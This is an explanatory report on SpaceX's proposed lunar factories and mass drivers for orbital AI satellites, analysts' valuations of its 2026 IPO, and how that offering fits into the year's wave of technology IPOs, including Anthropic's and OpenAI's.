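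The Moon's main advantage is that SpaceX could launch satellites from it without a rocket. A track on the ground can accelerate a satellite to the 2.4 kilometers per second needed to escape the Moon's gravity, and there is no air to slow or heat it. On Earth, a satellite would have to leave the track at about 11 kilometers per second to escape, and the heat and pressure of the lower atmosphere would destroy it.

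A mass driver is a long row of electromagnets that switch on and off in sequence to pull a carrier along the track. At the end, the carrier releases its load, brakes and returns. The length of the track depends on how much acceleration the load can stand:

track length = speed² ÷ (2 × acceleration)

The table gives results for a two-ton satellite, which is slightly heavier than AI1. The results exclude the carrier's mass and electrical losses. One g is the acceleration of gravity on Earth.

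| Acceleration | Track length | Time on the track | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 g | 96 km | 81 seconds | 70 megawatts |
| 10 g | 29 km | 24 seconds | 230 megawatts |
| 100 g | 2.9 km | 2.4 seconds | 2.3 gigawatts |
| 1,800 g | 160 m | 0.13 seconds | 42 gigawatts |

Adding a terawatt of capacity a year would take about 8.3 million satellites as powerful as AI1, or one launch every four seconds. If the satellites accelerated at 10 g, SpaceX would need several launch tracks or several satellites on one track at once.

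Suermann suggested sending lunar satellites to low Earth orbit, among other places. But a satellite falling toward Earth from the Moon arrives about 3 kilometers per second too fast to stay in a low orbit, so it would need a large engine or a heat shield to slow down. Musk's choice of deep space avoids both this problem and the crowding of low orbits, but signals take longer to arrive. At the Moon's distance, a signal takes at least 2.6 seconds to travel there and back, which would annoy someone chatting with Grok but hardly matter for a task that takes an AI agent hours.

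### Gerard O'Neill's mass driver

Engineers have built small mass drivers, although Musk described the device to xAI's staff as an idea from science fiction. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, developed the concept in the 1970s as part of a plan for huge settlements in space. He wanted to build the settlements from lunar material because launching so much mass from Earth would cost too much, which is essentially Musk's argument about satellites. The Space Review noted that the illustration Musk showed his staff looked much like concepts from O'Neill's time.

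O'Neill built a first model in 1976–77 with Henry Kolm of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a group of students. It was about 2.5 meters long and reached an acceleration of 33 g, enough for a final speed of roughly 40 meters per second. A lunar launcher needs 60 times that speed. Later models reached about 1,800 g.

Other machines have reached the necessary speed. In 2008 the US Navy fired a projectile of about three kilograms at 2.5 kilometers per second from an experimental railgun. A railgun is an electric gun whose projectile slides between two metal rails. The sliding wears out the rails, but a mass driver avoids this wear by holding its carrier up with magnets.

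O'Neill planned to throw packages of lunar soil, which can survive almost any acceleration, but satellites are much more delicate. The electronics in guided artillery shells survive more than 10,000 g, so engineers could probably toughen the chips, but folded solar arrays and radiators full of coolant would be harder to protect. Satellites on today's rockets usually experience no more than about 6 g. At 6 g, the track would be 48 kilometers long.

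### How much would still come from Earth?

SpaceX expects lunar material to supply "most of the mass" of each satellite, but that may not be enough to reduce the number of launches from Earth. A Starship has to refuel in low Earth orbit before going on to the Moon. If an empty ship weighs 120 tons and carries 100 tons of cargo one way, it needs about nine tanker flights, each delivering 100 tons of fuel. Landing 100 tons on the Moon therefore takes about ten launches, while putting 100 tons into low Earth orbit takes one.

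By this rough estimate, lunar factories would reduce the number of Starship launches only if less than a tenth of each satellite's mass came from Earth. The limit would be around 40% if SpaceX wanted the satellites in deep space, because a Starship going there from Earth would need to refuel too. But the satellites could avoid the need for refueling by climbing from low orbit with their own electric engines.

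Nvidia's current racks weigh roughly 1.5 tons, and the company wants the orbital version to weigh a third as much. That half-ton computer would make up about 30% of the mass of a satellite like AI1. SpaceX could ship only the bare chips and make the frames, cooling plates and wiring on the Moon, but it would need many more kinds of factory there. Making propellant on the Moon would also help, since oxygen makes up almost four-fifths of Starship's propellant by mass and more than 40% of lunar soil.

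The chips would almost certainly come from Earth for decades. Chip factories depend on thousands of specialized machines and very pure chemicals, and SpaceX has not yet built even Terafab, its planned chip project on Earth.

### What SpaceX would have to build first

| Requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refueling one Starship from another in orbit | Not yet attempted |
| Landing heavy cargo | No Starship has flown to the Moon |
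| Power through the lunar night | NASA plans power systems for 2029–2032 |
| Mining and refining | Tests on Earth with imitation lunar soil |
| Mass driver | Short laboratory models |

Night lasts about two weeks on most of the Moon. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive who now runs Phantom Space, told Gerut that a lunar factory would need nuclear power. Some ridges near the south pole are in sunlight for most of the year, so solar panels could supply more of the power there than Cantrell implied.

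The amount of power is a bigger problem. Aluminum smelters on Earth use about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. If lunar factories needed as much per kilogram of satellite, making 10 million tons a year would take 17 gigawatts of continuous power. In 2025 NASA asked companies about a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, and SpaceX would need about 170,000 reactors of 100 kilowatts each. More realistically, the first factories could make solar panels to power later ones, but robots would then have to keep expanding the site with very little help from people.

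Matthews said minerals on the Moon occur in roughly the same proportions as on Earth. That is broadly true of silicon and aluminum, but the Moon has very little carbon or hydrogen, which go into plastics and most coolants. The metals and silicon are also bound to oxygen. One way to separate them is to melt the soil at around 1,600°C and pass an electric current through it. Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had used this method in a laboratory on Earth to make solar cells from imitation lunar soil, with silicon more than 99.999% pure.

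Lunar dust is sharp, abrasive and electrically charged, so it sticks to solar panels and reduces their output. Matthews added that a single machine can be exposed to about −184°C and to temperatures above the boiling point of water at the same time. He expects robots to run the factories because human workers would cost too much and be in too much danger.

### NASA's schedule

SpaceX's first task on the Moon is to land astronauts for NASA's Artemis program. Scientific American reported in February that the landing had been delayed until 2028 at the earliest, partly because of problems with Starship. Starship has since reached orbit and returned to its launch tower, but the lunar version still has to refuel in orbit and land on the Moon.

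NASA is also paying for some of the equipment a lunar factory would need. On November 7 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion of cargo deliveries over the next decade, according to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It also picked SpaceX to launch communications test satellites on a Starship in 2028. The agency plans to build up power, transport and communications at its lunar base between 2029 and 2032, and to make the base livable after that. A small research outpost in the 2030s would give SpaceX useful experience, but it would have far less power and cargo traffic than a satellite factory.

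### From Mars to the Moon

For most of its history, SpaceX treated the Moon as a side project. In May 2025 Musk still planned to send 500 landers to Mars in 2033. On February 8, 2026, he announced that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon". He thought the Moon city might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for one on Mars.

Musk said SpaceX could learn faster on the Moon. A ship can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, while the planets line up for a trip to Mars only every 26 months, and that trip takes six months. This is a good reason to go to the Moon first, but as The Space Review pointed out, it has always been true, so it does not explain why SpaceX changed course in 2026.

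Money and politics explain the timing better. In December 2025 the White House called for a crewed Moon landing by 2028 and the start of an outpost there by 2030. Between December and early February, SpaceX told shareholders about a possible IPO, applied to launch up to a million satellites and bought xAI. A lunar factory fits a satellite and AI business far better than a city on Mars does.

Robert Zubrin, a leading advocate of Mars settlement, called the change "a huge mistake". He argued that the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city, and he doubted that lunar or orbital data centers could compete with those on the ground. His first objection matters less for a factory, which can rely on supplies from Earth as long as its satellites earn enough to pay for them. Musk said SpaceX would still begin a Mars city in about five to seven years.

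### When could it happen?

Musk has given a date for a lunar city but not for the factory or the mass driver. At a March event covered by Fortune (2026), he said he wanted people to "live long enough to see the mass driver on the moon". In August he told investors that the factories would come "faster than you think".

In its growth strategy, SpaceX gave no date for lunar manufacturing either, and it warned of hurdles in landing heavy equipment, generating power, refining at commercial scale and coping with dust, radiation and extreme temperatures. SpaceX said in one passage that a lunar base "will enable" terawatt-scale growth, but in another that it "will potentially enable" that growth if the company achieves its goal.

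The specialists Gerut interviewed were more confident about the idea than about the schedule. Cantrell called the plan "pure insanity" but also feasible and eventually very profitable, though he was unsure he would live to see it happen. Ryan Westerdahl, who runs the satellite company Turion Space, said Musk is "usually off by a few years". Cantrell, Westerdahl and Matthews all used to work for SpaceX and now run space companies, so their optimism deserves some caution.

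The first cargo landing could plausibly be a few years late, since it needs only a working Starship and refueling in orbit. The factory is more likely to take decades, because it needs several industries that nobody has tried on the Moon, and each depends on the others. SpaceX has until November 2040 to complete the million satellites in its FCC license, and it will almost certainly have to build them all on Earth and launch them from there.

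## How much of the share price rested on AI in orbit?

At its IPO price of $135 a share, SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion, about 95 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Companies in the S&P 500 were trading at about three times sales, according to Albergotti's *Why SpaceX defies valuations* (2026). Meta went public at 22 times sales and Google at 12, as Owens, Sharma and colleagues at the research firm Morningstar reported in *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (2026).

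Some accounts put SpaceX's valuation at 67 times revenue, and Multiples.vc gives both 67 and roughly 90 for almost the same valuation. The 67 figure is wrong for the IPO. It is probably left over from February's merger, which valued the company at $1.25 trillion, or 67 times its 2025 revenue.

The multiple has since fallen because revenue has grown quickly. At the late-November share price, SpaceX was worth roughly 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

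David Kirsch and Brent Goldfarb, professors at the University of Maryland's Smith School, argued in June that the valuation reflected hopes for AI and orbital computing as much as the current business. That is plausible, but SpaceX can earn a lot from AI without putting computers in orbit. An analyst has to value the company in parts to separate orbital computing from the rest of its AI business.

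### How to value a company in parts

For each business, the analyst forecasts revenue, the operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) and the investment needed for growth. Whatever cash remains after taxes belongs to the investors. Cash that arrives later is worth less, so the analyst discounts it:

value today = cash in year n ÷ (1 + discount rate)ⁿ

At a discount rate of 8.4%, $100 received in ten years is worth about $45 today. At Morningstar's 9.3%, it is worth $41. The analyst adds up the discounted values for every year and business, adds the company's cash, subtracts its debt and divides by the number of shares.

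A quicker method multiplies each business's sales by the multiple at which similar companies trade. No company is much like SpaceX, so the results vary widely. *SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026), a report from Morningstar's data company PitchBook, valued SpaceX at $289 billion using the median multiples of comparable companies and at $1.67 trillion after adjusting for growth.

### $1.3 trillion without a forecast for orbit

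In April, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for publishing his valuations of companies, built a model to value SpaceX and described it in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*. He updated the model in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (2026) after SpaceX published its prospectus. The table shows his targets for 2036 and the operating profits they imply.

| Business | Revenue | Operating margin | Operating profit |
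|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $70 billion | 45% | $32 billion |
| Starlink | $120 billion | 60% | $72 billion |
| AI | $160 billion | 25% | $40 billion |
| Possible new businesses (April estimate) | $50 billion | 30% | $15 billion |

Damodaran doubled his AI revenue target because of the prospectus, but he cut the margin from 45% to 25% because competition and high costs were already reducing AI profits, so his AI profit target barely changed. Including $75 billion from the IPO, he valued SpaceX at about $1.3 trillion, or $100 a share.

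Damodaran made no separate forecast for orbital computing. His examples of possible new businesses were space travel, satellite broadband good enough to compete with fiber, and a version of Grok that wins over corporate customers. His valuation was about $470 billion, or 27%, below the IPO price. Investors who shared his other forecasts could have been paying the difference for orbital computing, but others could have paid it because they expected more from Starlink or from AI on the ground.

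He also acknowledged the uncertainty. When he ran his April model 10,000 times with varying inputs, the median value was $1.29 trillion, and $1.75 trillion was within the range of results. He thought a buyer at that price would have little or no room for gains.

### Morningstar's three scenarios

Morningstar modeled orbit explicitly. Its first valuation, in *When Unicorns Fly*, was $780 billion, which Quartz (2026) broke down into $611 billion for rockets and Starlink and $170 billion for AI. On June 8, Owens and colleagues put the shares at $63 each, or about $830 billion in total, including the money from the IPO. They gave AI three possible outcomes:

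| | Moonshot | Minimum viable product | No Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital data centers | Cheaper than the ground | Viable, with limits | Abandoned around 2028 |
| Orbital computing in 2035 | 11.6 gigawatts | 2.4 gigawatts | None |
| Yearly revenue from orbit in 2035 | $225 billion | $47 billion | None |
| Value of the AI business | $1,370 billion | $284 billion | −$82 billion |
| Value of SpaceX per share | $154 | $70 | $41 |
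| Probability | 7% | 50% | 43% |
| Contribution to expected AI value | $96 billion | $142 billion | −$35 billion |

In the Moonshot scenario, the whole company is worth $1.97 trillion. At a 7% probability, that scenario adds $96 billion to SpaceX's expected value, or $7.56 a share. This is only 12% of Morningstar's $63 a share, but it understates how much the valuation depends on orbital data centers, because the middle scenario also needs them to work.

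A better measure is the $285 billion difference between the AI business's expected value of $203 billion and its value of −$82 billion in the No Go scenario, where the orbital plan fails. That is about $22 a share, or roughly a third of Morningstar's valuation. It slightly overstates the value of the orbital plan, because in the No Go scenario SpaceX has already wasted tens of billions of dollars on it.

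Morningstar's assumptions about orbit are fairly generous. A 50% chance of a viable business looks high, since most independent estimates put the cost of computing in orbit well above the cost on the ground. Morningstar also assumes in all three scenarios that Starship will fly 340 times a year by 2035, with 85% reusability. The Moonshot figures are not quite consistent either, since 59,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each would supply 5.9 gigawatts, about half the stated total.

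Morningstar was more cautious about revenue. It assumed about $20 billion a year per gigawatt in both successful scenarios, a third less than Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX for computers on the ground.

Owens and colleagues calculated that to justify $135 a share, an investor would have to give the Moonshot scenario a 77% chance and the middle scenario 23%, with no chance of failure. At those odds, AI in orbit would account for $94 of the share price, or 70%.

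But investors could also reach $135 by valuing Starlink more highly, so the share of the price that rested on AI in orbit depends heavily on what Starlink is worth. Owens and colleagues at Morningstar valued rockets and Starlink together at $40 a share, or about $525 billion. Granda valued them at $1.5 trillion, most of the IPO price, before counting any AI. Granda's figure requires paying nearly 100 times this year's expected Starlink revenue, so the lower one is easier to defend.

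### What the banks expected

The banks that sold the shares were far more optimistic. Goldman Sachs forecast revenue of $474 billion in 2030, including nearly $322 billion from AI, according to Outlook Business. Evercore expected $755 billion from AI alone in 2031. Reuters reported that Goldman's AI forecast was $15.6 billion for 2026 and $34.5 billion for 2027. SpaceX will probably beat the 2026 figure, since it had already taken in $10.9 billion by the end of September. To grow from Goldman's 2027 forecast to its 2030 forecast, AI revenue would have to more than double each year on average.

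Banks that work on an IPO usually wait 25 days before publishing research on the company. When that period ended in July, 17 of SpaceX's 23 banks set price targets, which forecast the share price 12 to 18 months ahead. In *SpaceX stock falls back to earth shortly after Wall Street analysts release*, Tully (2026) reported a range from $190 to $800 and a median of $225. Fourteen were between $200 and $250. Averages were higher, at $236 in The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026) and $247 in Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026), partly because of Raymond James's $800 target.

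| Who | Worked on the IPO? | Value or target per share | Assumption about orbital computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | No | $63 | 11.6 gigawatts in 2035 at best |
| Damodaran | No | About $100 | No separate forecast |
| Goldman Sachs | Yes | $205 | 26 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
| JPMorgan | Yes | $225 | New capacity moves to orbit after 2029 |
| Morgan Stanley | Yes | $300 | Part of an AI business worth half the target |

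Press accounts of the banks' research give no separate dollar value for orbital computing. Morgan Stanley came closest, attributing roughly half of its $300 price target to AI, on the ground and in orbit combined, and half to the space and Starlink businesses, according to Evans (2026), in *SpaceX*. Orbital computing therefore accounted for at most about $150 of the target. The rocket business accounted for only about $8, according to a Financial Times column quoted by Pixel Envy. Morgan Stanley also gave a pessimistic value of $75 and an optimistic one of $600, a range it called "intentionally wide".

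Goldman made the boldest forecast for orbit. According to fasterplease's *Wall Street on SpaceX*, the bank expected 175,000 AI satellites with 26 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2030. That is more than twice Morningstar's best case, and five years sooner. At Morningstar's revenue per gigawatt, a fleet that size would earn about $500 billion a year, more than Goldman expected from all of SpaceX's AI in 2030. So even if many of the satellites arrived late that year, they probably account for a large part of Goldman's AI revenue forecast. The Miami Herald also described space-based computing as critical to the bank's optimistic case.

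Goldman's forecast is very hard to believe. Launching 175,000 AI1 satellites would take about 3,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tons each. SpaceX plans its first launch for late 2027, so it would need to fly about 1,000 times a year for about three years. It has approvals complete or in progress for 145 flights a year, and Morgan Stanley expected only 375 in 2030.

JPMorgan's forecast is more plausible. Reuters reported that the bank expected SpaceX to have about nine gigawatts of computing on the ground by 2029 and to add capacity in orbit only after that.

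### Who paid for the research?

The banks could expect more work from SpaceX after the IPO. Goldman thought the company would need to borrow about $270 billion by 2030. Morgan Stanley expected it to need to raise $84 billion a year from 2027 to 2034, about $670 billion in all. Even at the IPO's unusually low fee of 0.66%, raising that much would earn banks $4.4 billion. Axios pointed out that a bank could lose that business if its analyst rated SpaceX a "sell".

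William Blair's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Research Initiation* (2026) disclosed that SpaceX had been a paying client within the previous year. The firm rated 73% of the companies it covered as buys and 1% as sells, so its optimism extended beyond SpaceX.

Analysts without a role in the IPO reached much lower figures. Keith Snyder of the research firm CFRA rated the shares a sell in June with a target of $115, according to *SpaceX's First Wall Street Bear Just Placed A Sell Rating* (2026). The banks' lowest target was 65% higher. Price targets for next year are normally somewhat higher than estimates of today's value, but not by 65%.

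The banks may have been right despite the conflict, and honest analysts can disagree widely about a company this unusual. But Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Tully that the banks seemed to take the current price and add about the same increase as everyone else. The targets do look like that, since nine of them fell between $200 and $225, and the shares had closed at $160 the day before most of the research came out.

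### The case against the price

Fortune (2026) reported on a model by David Trainer, who runs the investment research firm New Constructs, in which SpaceX would need $1.1 trillion of revenue in 2035 to justify a $1.75 trillion valuation and give investors a return of about 10% a year. Its revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year for ten years. No American company had ever taken in more in a year than Amazon's recent $742 billion.

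Even if satellites can run AI chips, by Trainer's calculation SpaceX must still sell a vast amount of computing at a good profit. Anthony Milovantsev of the consultancy Altman Solon told Reuters that orbital data centers were at least ten years from displacing any on the ground.

Damodaran worried most that SpaceX would overestimate the AI market and keep investing after the mistake became clear. Musk's voting control would leave other shareholders unable to stop it. The danger has grown since June, because SpaceX's capital spending now exceeds its revenue.

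### The case for it

Albergotti thought comparing the company's sales multiple with other companies' was "a pretty silly exercise", because buyers were paying for what SpaceX might become. Damodaran, who would not buy at $135, partly agreed. He called it lazy to reject a young company just because it loses money or trades at a high multiple, and preferred to argue about the size of its markets and its likely margins.

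Supporters can point to Starlink, which is profitable. Its subscribers doubled to 10.3 million in the year to March 2026. Average revenue per subscriber has fallen by a third since 2024, to $66 a month, but its profit margins have improved.

The computing leases support a higher valuation even without orbital data centers. In June, Granda attributed about $1 trillion of SpaceX's market value to AI and tied it to the leases with Anthropic and Google, which were then worth $26 billion a year. He thought this value depended on computers remaining scarce and customers not leaving, rather than on Grok beating its rivals. SpaceX's AI revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion in the third quarter, a level Morningstar had not expected until 2030 even in its best case.

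Macquarie, which set a price target of $250, argued for the orbital data centers themselves. According to Webull, the bank accepted SpaceX's argument about the limits of data centers on the ground and added that winning only a fraction of future AI demand could support a much higher valuation.

Supporters also cite Musk's record. Granda tracked 51 promises by SpaceX, 41 of which had a clear outcome. SpaceX kept 66% of those 41, but only 17% on time, and the late ones were late by an average of 2.2 years. The company delivered every rocket and crewed spacecraft it promised but missed most of its targets for launch frequency. Starmind will need both new hardware and frequent launches.

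At Morningstar's 9.3% discount rate, delaying all of a project's cash flows by two years reduces its value by about 16%, so a delay alone would not ruin the investment. The loss would be larger if SpaceX kept spending during the delay or if rivals caught up.

### What can the falling share price tell us?

SpaceX shares peaked at $211 in June, 37% above Morningstar's estimate of their value if the company succeeds in orbit. By that estimate, even certain success with orbital data centers would not justify the peak, so the fall from $211 to $154 is weak evidence about them. The small number of tradable shares better explains the peak and much of the drop.

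Below $154, doubts about AI in orbit could matter more. An investor who rules out failure has to give the Moonshot scenario a 77% chance at $135 and a 68% chance at the late-November price of $127.44. But SpaceX's borrowing, heavy spending, the release of locked-up shares and changes in the wider market could all have moved the price by about $8.

SpaceX's shares fell 12% in the month to November 27, despite good news for the orbital plan. During that month, the company caught a Starship returning from orbit and received its FCC license. Investors may have expected both events, or sales by early shareholders may have outweighed them. Either way, the decline is weak evidence that investors lost faith in computing in orbit.

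The license should change these valuations only slightly. It removes one way the orbital plan could fail, but Morningstar's main doubts were about engineering and cost. In Morningstar's model, moving one percentage point of probability from the No Go scenario to the Moonshot adds a little over $1 a share. SpaceX's growing revenue from computers on the ground matters more. If that revenue lasts, it can justify more of the share price, so less of the price depends on AI in orbit.

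A low share price could also hurt the orbital plan directly, because SpaceX may have to sell more shares to pay for it. Morgan Stanley expects the company to need $84 billion a year. To raise that much by selling shares, SpaceX would have to sell about 5% of the company each year at $127 a share, or less than 3% at $225, the banks' median target.

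## How does the offering fit into the 2026 wave of technology IPOs?

On the day SpaceX's filing leaked, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026) described the offering as the first of a possible "trio of mega-IPOs", ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December Anthropic had listed too, and OpenAI had put off its IPO until 2027.

| Company | Status | Money raised | Valuation | Latest share price |
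|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Listed June 12 at $135 | $75 billion, or $86.2 billion with the banks' extra shares | $1.77 trillion at the IPO | $127.44 on November 27, down 6% |
| Anthropic | Listed November 19 at $83 | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion at the IPO | $114.44 on the morning of December 4, up 38% |
| OpenAI | IPO expected in the first half of 2027 | Seeking up to $20 billion privately | $1.25 trillion target | None |

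Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but found enough demand to charge more. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, so its value rose by more than half in six months.

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called Anthropic's IPO the largest in history, comparing it with SpaceX's original $75 billion. Counting only the original shares, Anthropic's IPO was larger, with 980 million shares sold for $81.3 billion. SpaceX's final total was higher than that, but Anthropic's will pass $93 billion if its banks have the usual option on another 15% and use all of it.

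Anthropic's shares have swung even more than SpaceX's. They opened at $111.50 and fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon. The following week they dropped to $73.85, below the offer price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reported a record of $124.17 on December 4, minutes before another fall. Like SpaceX, Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares, and a float that small makes large swings more likely.

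OpenAI has had more trouble. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. By September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that it has since cut both figures because investors showed less interest than it expected. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue has also stalled at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter.

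### A record year, with one caveat

In April, American Bazaar (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that US IPOs could raise a record $160 billion in 2026 if the big companies went public. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised more than that.

| Period | US IPO proceeds |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About $65 billion |
| 2000 | About $65 billion |
| 2021 | About $119 billion |
| First half of 2026 | More than $137 billion |
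| First half of 2026 plus Anthropic | More than $218 billion |

The figures for earlier years come from Jay Ritter's IPO statistics, and those for 1999 and 2000 would roughly double if adjusted for inflation. The SEC (2026) counted 208 IPOs in the first half of 2026, but its count probably includes blank-check companies, which raise money first and look for a business to buy later. Ritter excludes these companies, which raised more than $160 billion in 2021. So 2026 is a record for companies with an actual business, but not necessarily for all IPOs.

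SpaceX supplied between 55% and 63% of the first-half total, depending on whether the SEC counted the banks' extra shares. It will account for at most 40% of the full-year total. Companies worldwide had raised $227.3 billion in IPOs by early October, the most since 2021, according to PwC figures in Investment Week's *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (2026).

### Why so many companies went to the public at once

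AI companies need more money than private investors seem willing to supply. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that Anthropic had signed leases and other contracts committing it to spend about $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months. Anthropic's own share of the IPO money was $79.4 billion before fees, which covers the first year of commitments but less than a tenth of the total.

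OpenAI is now seeking only about a quarter as much from private investors as SpaceX or Anthropic raised from the public. Borrowing has also become more expensive, partly because lenders worry that AI companies already owe too much. Even Alphabet, Google's very profitable parent company, sold $85 billion of shares this year, according to *SpaceX领衔，美国上半年股票发售额达2510亿美元，创历史新高* (杨, 2026).

Early investors and employees also wanted a way to sell their shares, and the listings gave them a public market to sell in later. They sold very little in the IPOs themselves. Existing holders supplied 2.4% of the shares in Anthropic's offering and none in SpaceX's.

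Companies also had reasons to hurry. In June, bankers expected many of them to list in the third quarter, before the US midterm elections could unsettle the market. AI stocks did fall sharply after Democrats won in November, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi cut the odds of an Anthropic IPO this year from almost 90% to below 60%, according to TMTPost's *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？*. Anthropic still listed two weeks later and sold more than SpaceX had originally offered, so going first mattered less than it had seemed to in April.

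### Smaller AI listings

| Company | Business | Planned or completed IPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | AI chips | $6.38 billion | Listed in May |
| SoftBank's energy business | Energy | Not stated | Put off in September |
| Holtec | Nuclear power | Not stated | Put off in September |
| Oura | Smart rings | $2.2 billion, at a valuation of $15.6 billion | Postponed on September 29 |
| Firmus | AI data centers in Australia | $5 billion, at a valuation of $30.6 billion | Cancelled on October 9 |
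| AirTrunk | Data centers | About $1.5 billion, in Singapore | Reported to have paused in October |
| Nscale | AI cloud computing | $35 billion, probably its valuation | Considering a delay in November |

Cerebras was one of the most popular technology IPOs of the first half of 2026. It raised its price range and then sold its shares well above it, but within a month they had fallen back to about the offer price. Newly listed US companies did better on average. By late June they had returned almost 16%, weighted by size, about twice as much as the S&P 500.

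The IPO market weakened in September. Goswami (2026), in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, reported that the leading AI investments were holding up but smaller deals were struggling. By October, Chittum (2026), in *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?*, was asking whether Anthropic could rescue the year's IPO market. A week before Anthropic set its IPO price, Nscale was reported to be considering a delay to its own offering (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia-backed Nscale considers delaying $35 billion IPO*, 2026).

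The AI startup Firmus cancelled its $5 billion IPO even though it had Nvidia as a shareholder and OpenAI and Meta as customers. *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (Huxiu, 2026) reported that Firmus was running only 42 megawatts of computing, less than 5% of its one-gigawatt goal, and that its debts could reach $30 billion once it finished building. Firmus considered cutting its share price by a quarter but still could not find enough buyers. *Nvidia-backed AI startup Firmus abruptly cancels $5 billion IPO* (Levi, 2026) reported that investors had questioned the valuation.

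SpaceX had no AI computers in orbit, but its investors were also buying a stake in Starlink, which made a profit. A company with only the orbital plan to sell would probably have found the autumn market very difficult.

### Did SpaceX take money from other companies?

There is little sign that SpaceX's $86 billion sale left investors with less to spend on other new shares. Excluding SpaceX, US IPOs raised $51 billion to $62 billion in the first half of 2026, about twice the $27 billion of a year earlier. But SpaceX's sale came less than three weeks before the half ended, so these figures mainly show that investors did not hold back while they waited for it.

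The best evidence that money was available after SpaceX's sale is Anthropic's IPO, which raised a similar amount five months later at a price above its range. Oura's case also suggests this. When it postponed its IPO, investors had ordered about four times as many shares as it was offering, and the dispute was over the price. In July, *Why the 2026 IPO boom is about to broaden beyond AI mega-deals* (Estrada, 2026) described investors looking at new sectors after SpaceX's listing. SpaceX's sale was large for an IPO but equal to only roughly 0.1% of the value of all US shares.

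Kristen Grippi, a banker at Evercore, credited foreign and individual investors with absorbing the year's huge IPOs. CFi.CN's *散户力量推动IPO市场 工业AI链成2026主线* (2026) quoted her as saying individuals received 20% of SpaceX's offering, less than the 30% the company had planned, and about 15% of Anthropic's. Bankers earn fees from IPOs, so they have an interest in describing the market as healthy.

AI companies as a group may have crowded out other IPOs, though that doesn't mean SpaceX did. Eddie Molloy of Morgan Stanley said in June that AI companies' demand for capital was driving the IPO market more than the private equity sales that bankers had expected for years, and that some deals outside AI were still waiting.

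### Did SpaceX's fall make investors warier?

High private valuations and higher interest rates explain the postponements that began in September better than the fall in SpaceX's share price does. The shares fell below their offer price in July, so the timing does fit the claim that the fall frightened investors. But Huxiu blamed private funding rounds that had pushed valuations too high before companies listed. Firmus's valuation, for example, had risen about 23-fold in a year. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates in September, which makes distant profits worth less today. At Morningstar's discount rate of 9.3%, a rise of one percentage point cuts the present value of a profit ten years away by about 9%.

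The timing also suggests that SpaceX's fall was probably not the main cause of the caution, though it may have added to it. Cerebras had lost its early gains by late June, before SpaceX fell below its offer price, and news of OpenAI's delay was already unsettling investors in AI stocks.

November was much worse, for reasons that had little to do with SpaceX. Investors worried about Nvidia's leadership, the cost of building AI and a tougher Congress. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's debut, the Nasdaq Composite fell 1,261 points, about 5%. *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (Venema, 2026) reported that all three main US indexes were in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. A week later, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst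 November since 2008.

Ortutay reported that Texas and Georgia had elected governors who promised to stop new data center construction. Their election could help SpaceX's orbital plan.

### Space stocks on April 1

Other space companies' shares rose as soon as the filing leaked. Bloomberg Law's *Space, Satellite Stocks Rise After Reports SpaceX Filed for IPO* (2026) listed nine that had gained by midday in New York:

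| Company | Rise |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Machines | 12% |
| York Space Systems | 11% |
| Satellogic | 10.2% |
| Globalstar | 9.3% |
| Spire Global | 8.6% |
| Firefly Aerospace | 8.2% |
| Rocket Lab | 6.5% |
| AST SpaceMobile | 6.0% |
| EchoStar | 5.1% |

The average gain was 8.5%, although a list of notable risers overstates the effect on the whole industry. EchoStar had a direct reason to rise because it had agreed in 2025 to sell radio frequencies to SpaceX, partly for SpaceX shares. For the others, the news mainly suggested that investors would pay high prices for space companies. But several of them compete with SpaceX, which was about to get far more money to spend. Since June, investors have also been able to buy SpaceX itself, so they have less need for smaller space companies as substitutes.

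### How like 1999 is it?

| | Technology IPOs, 1999–2000 | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 to 5 years (median) | 24 years |
| Yearly sales | About $12 million (median) | $18.7 billion |
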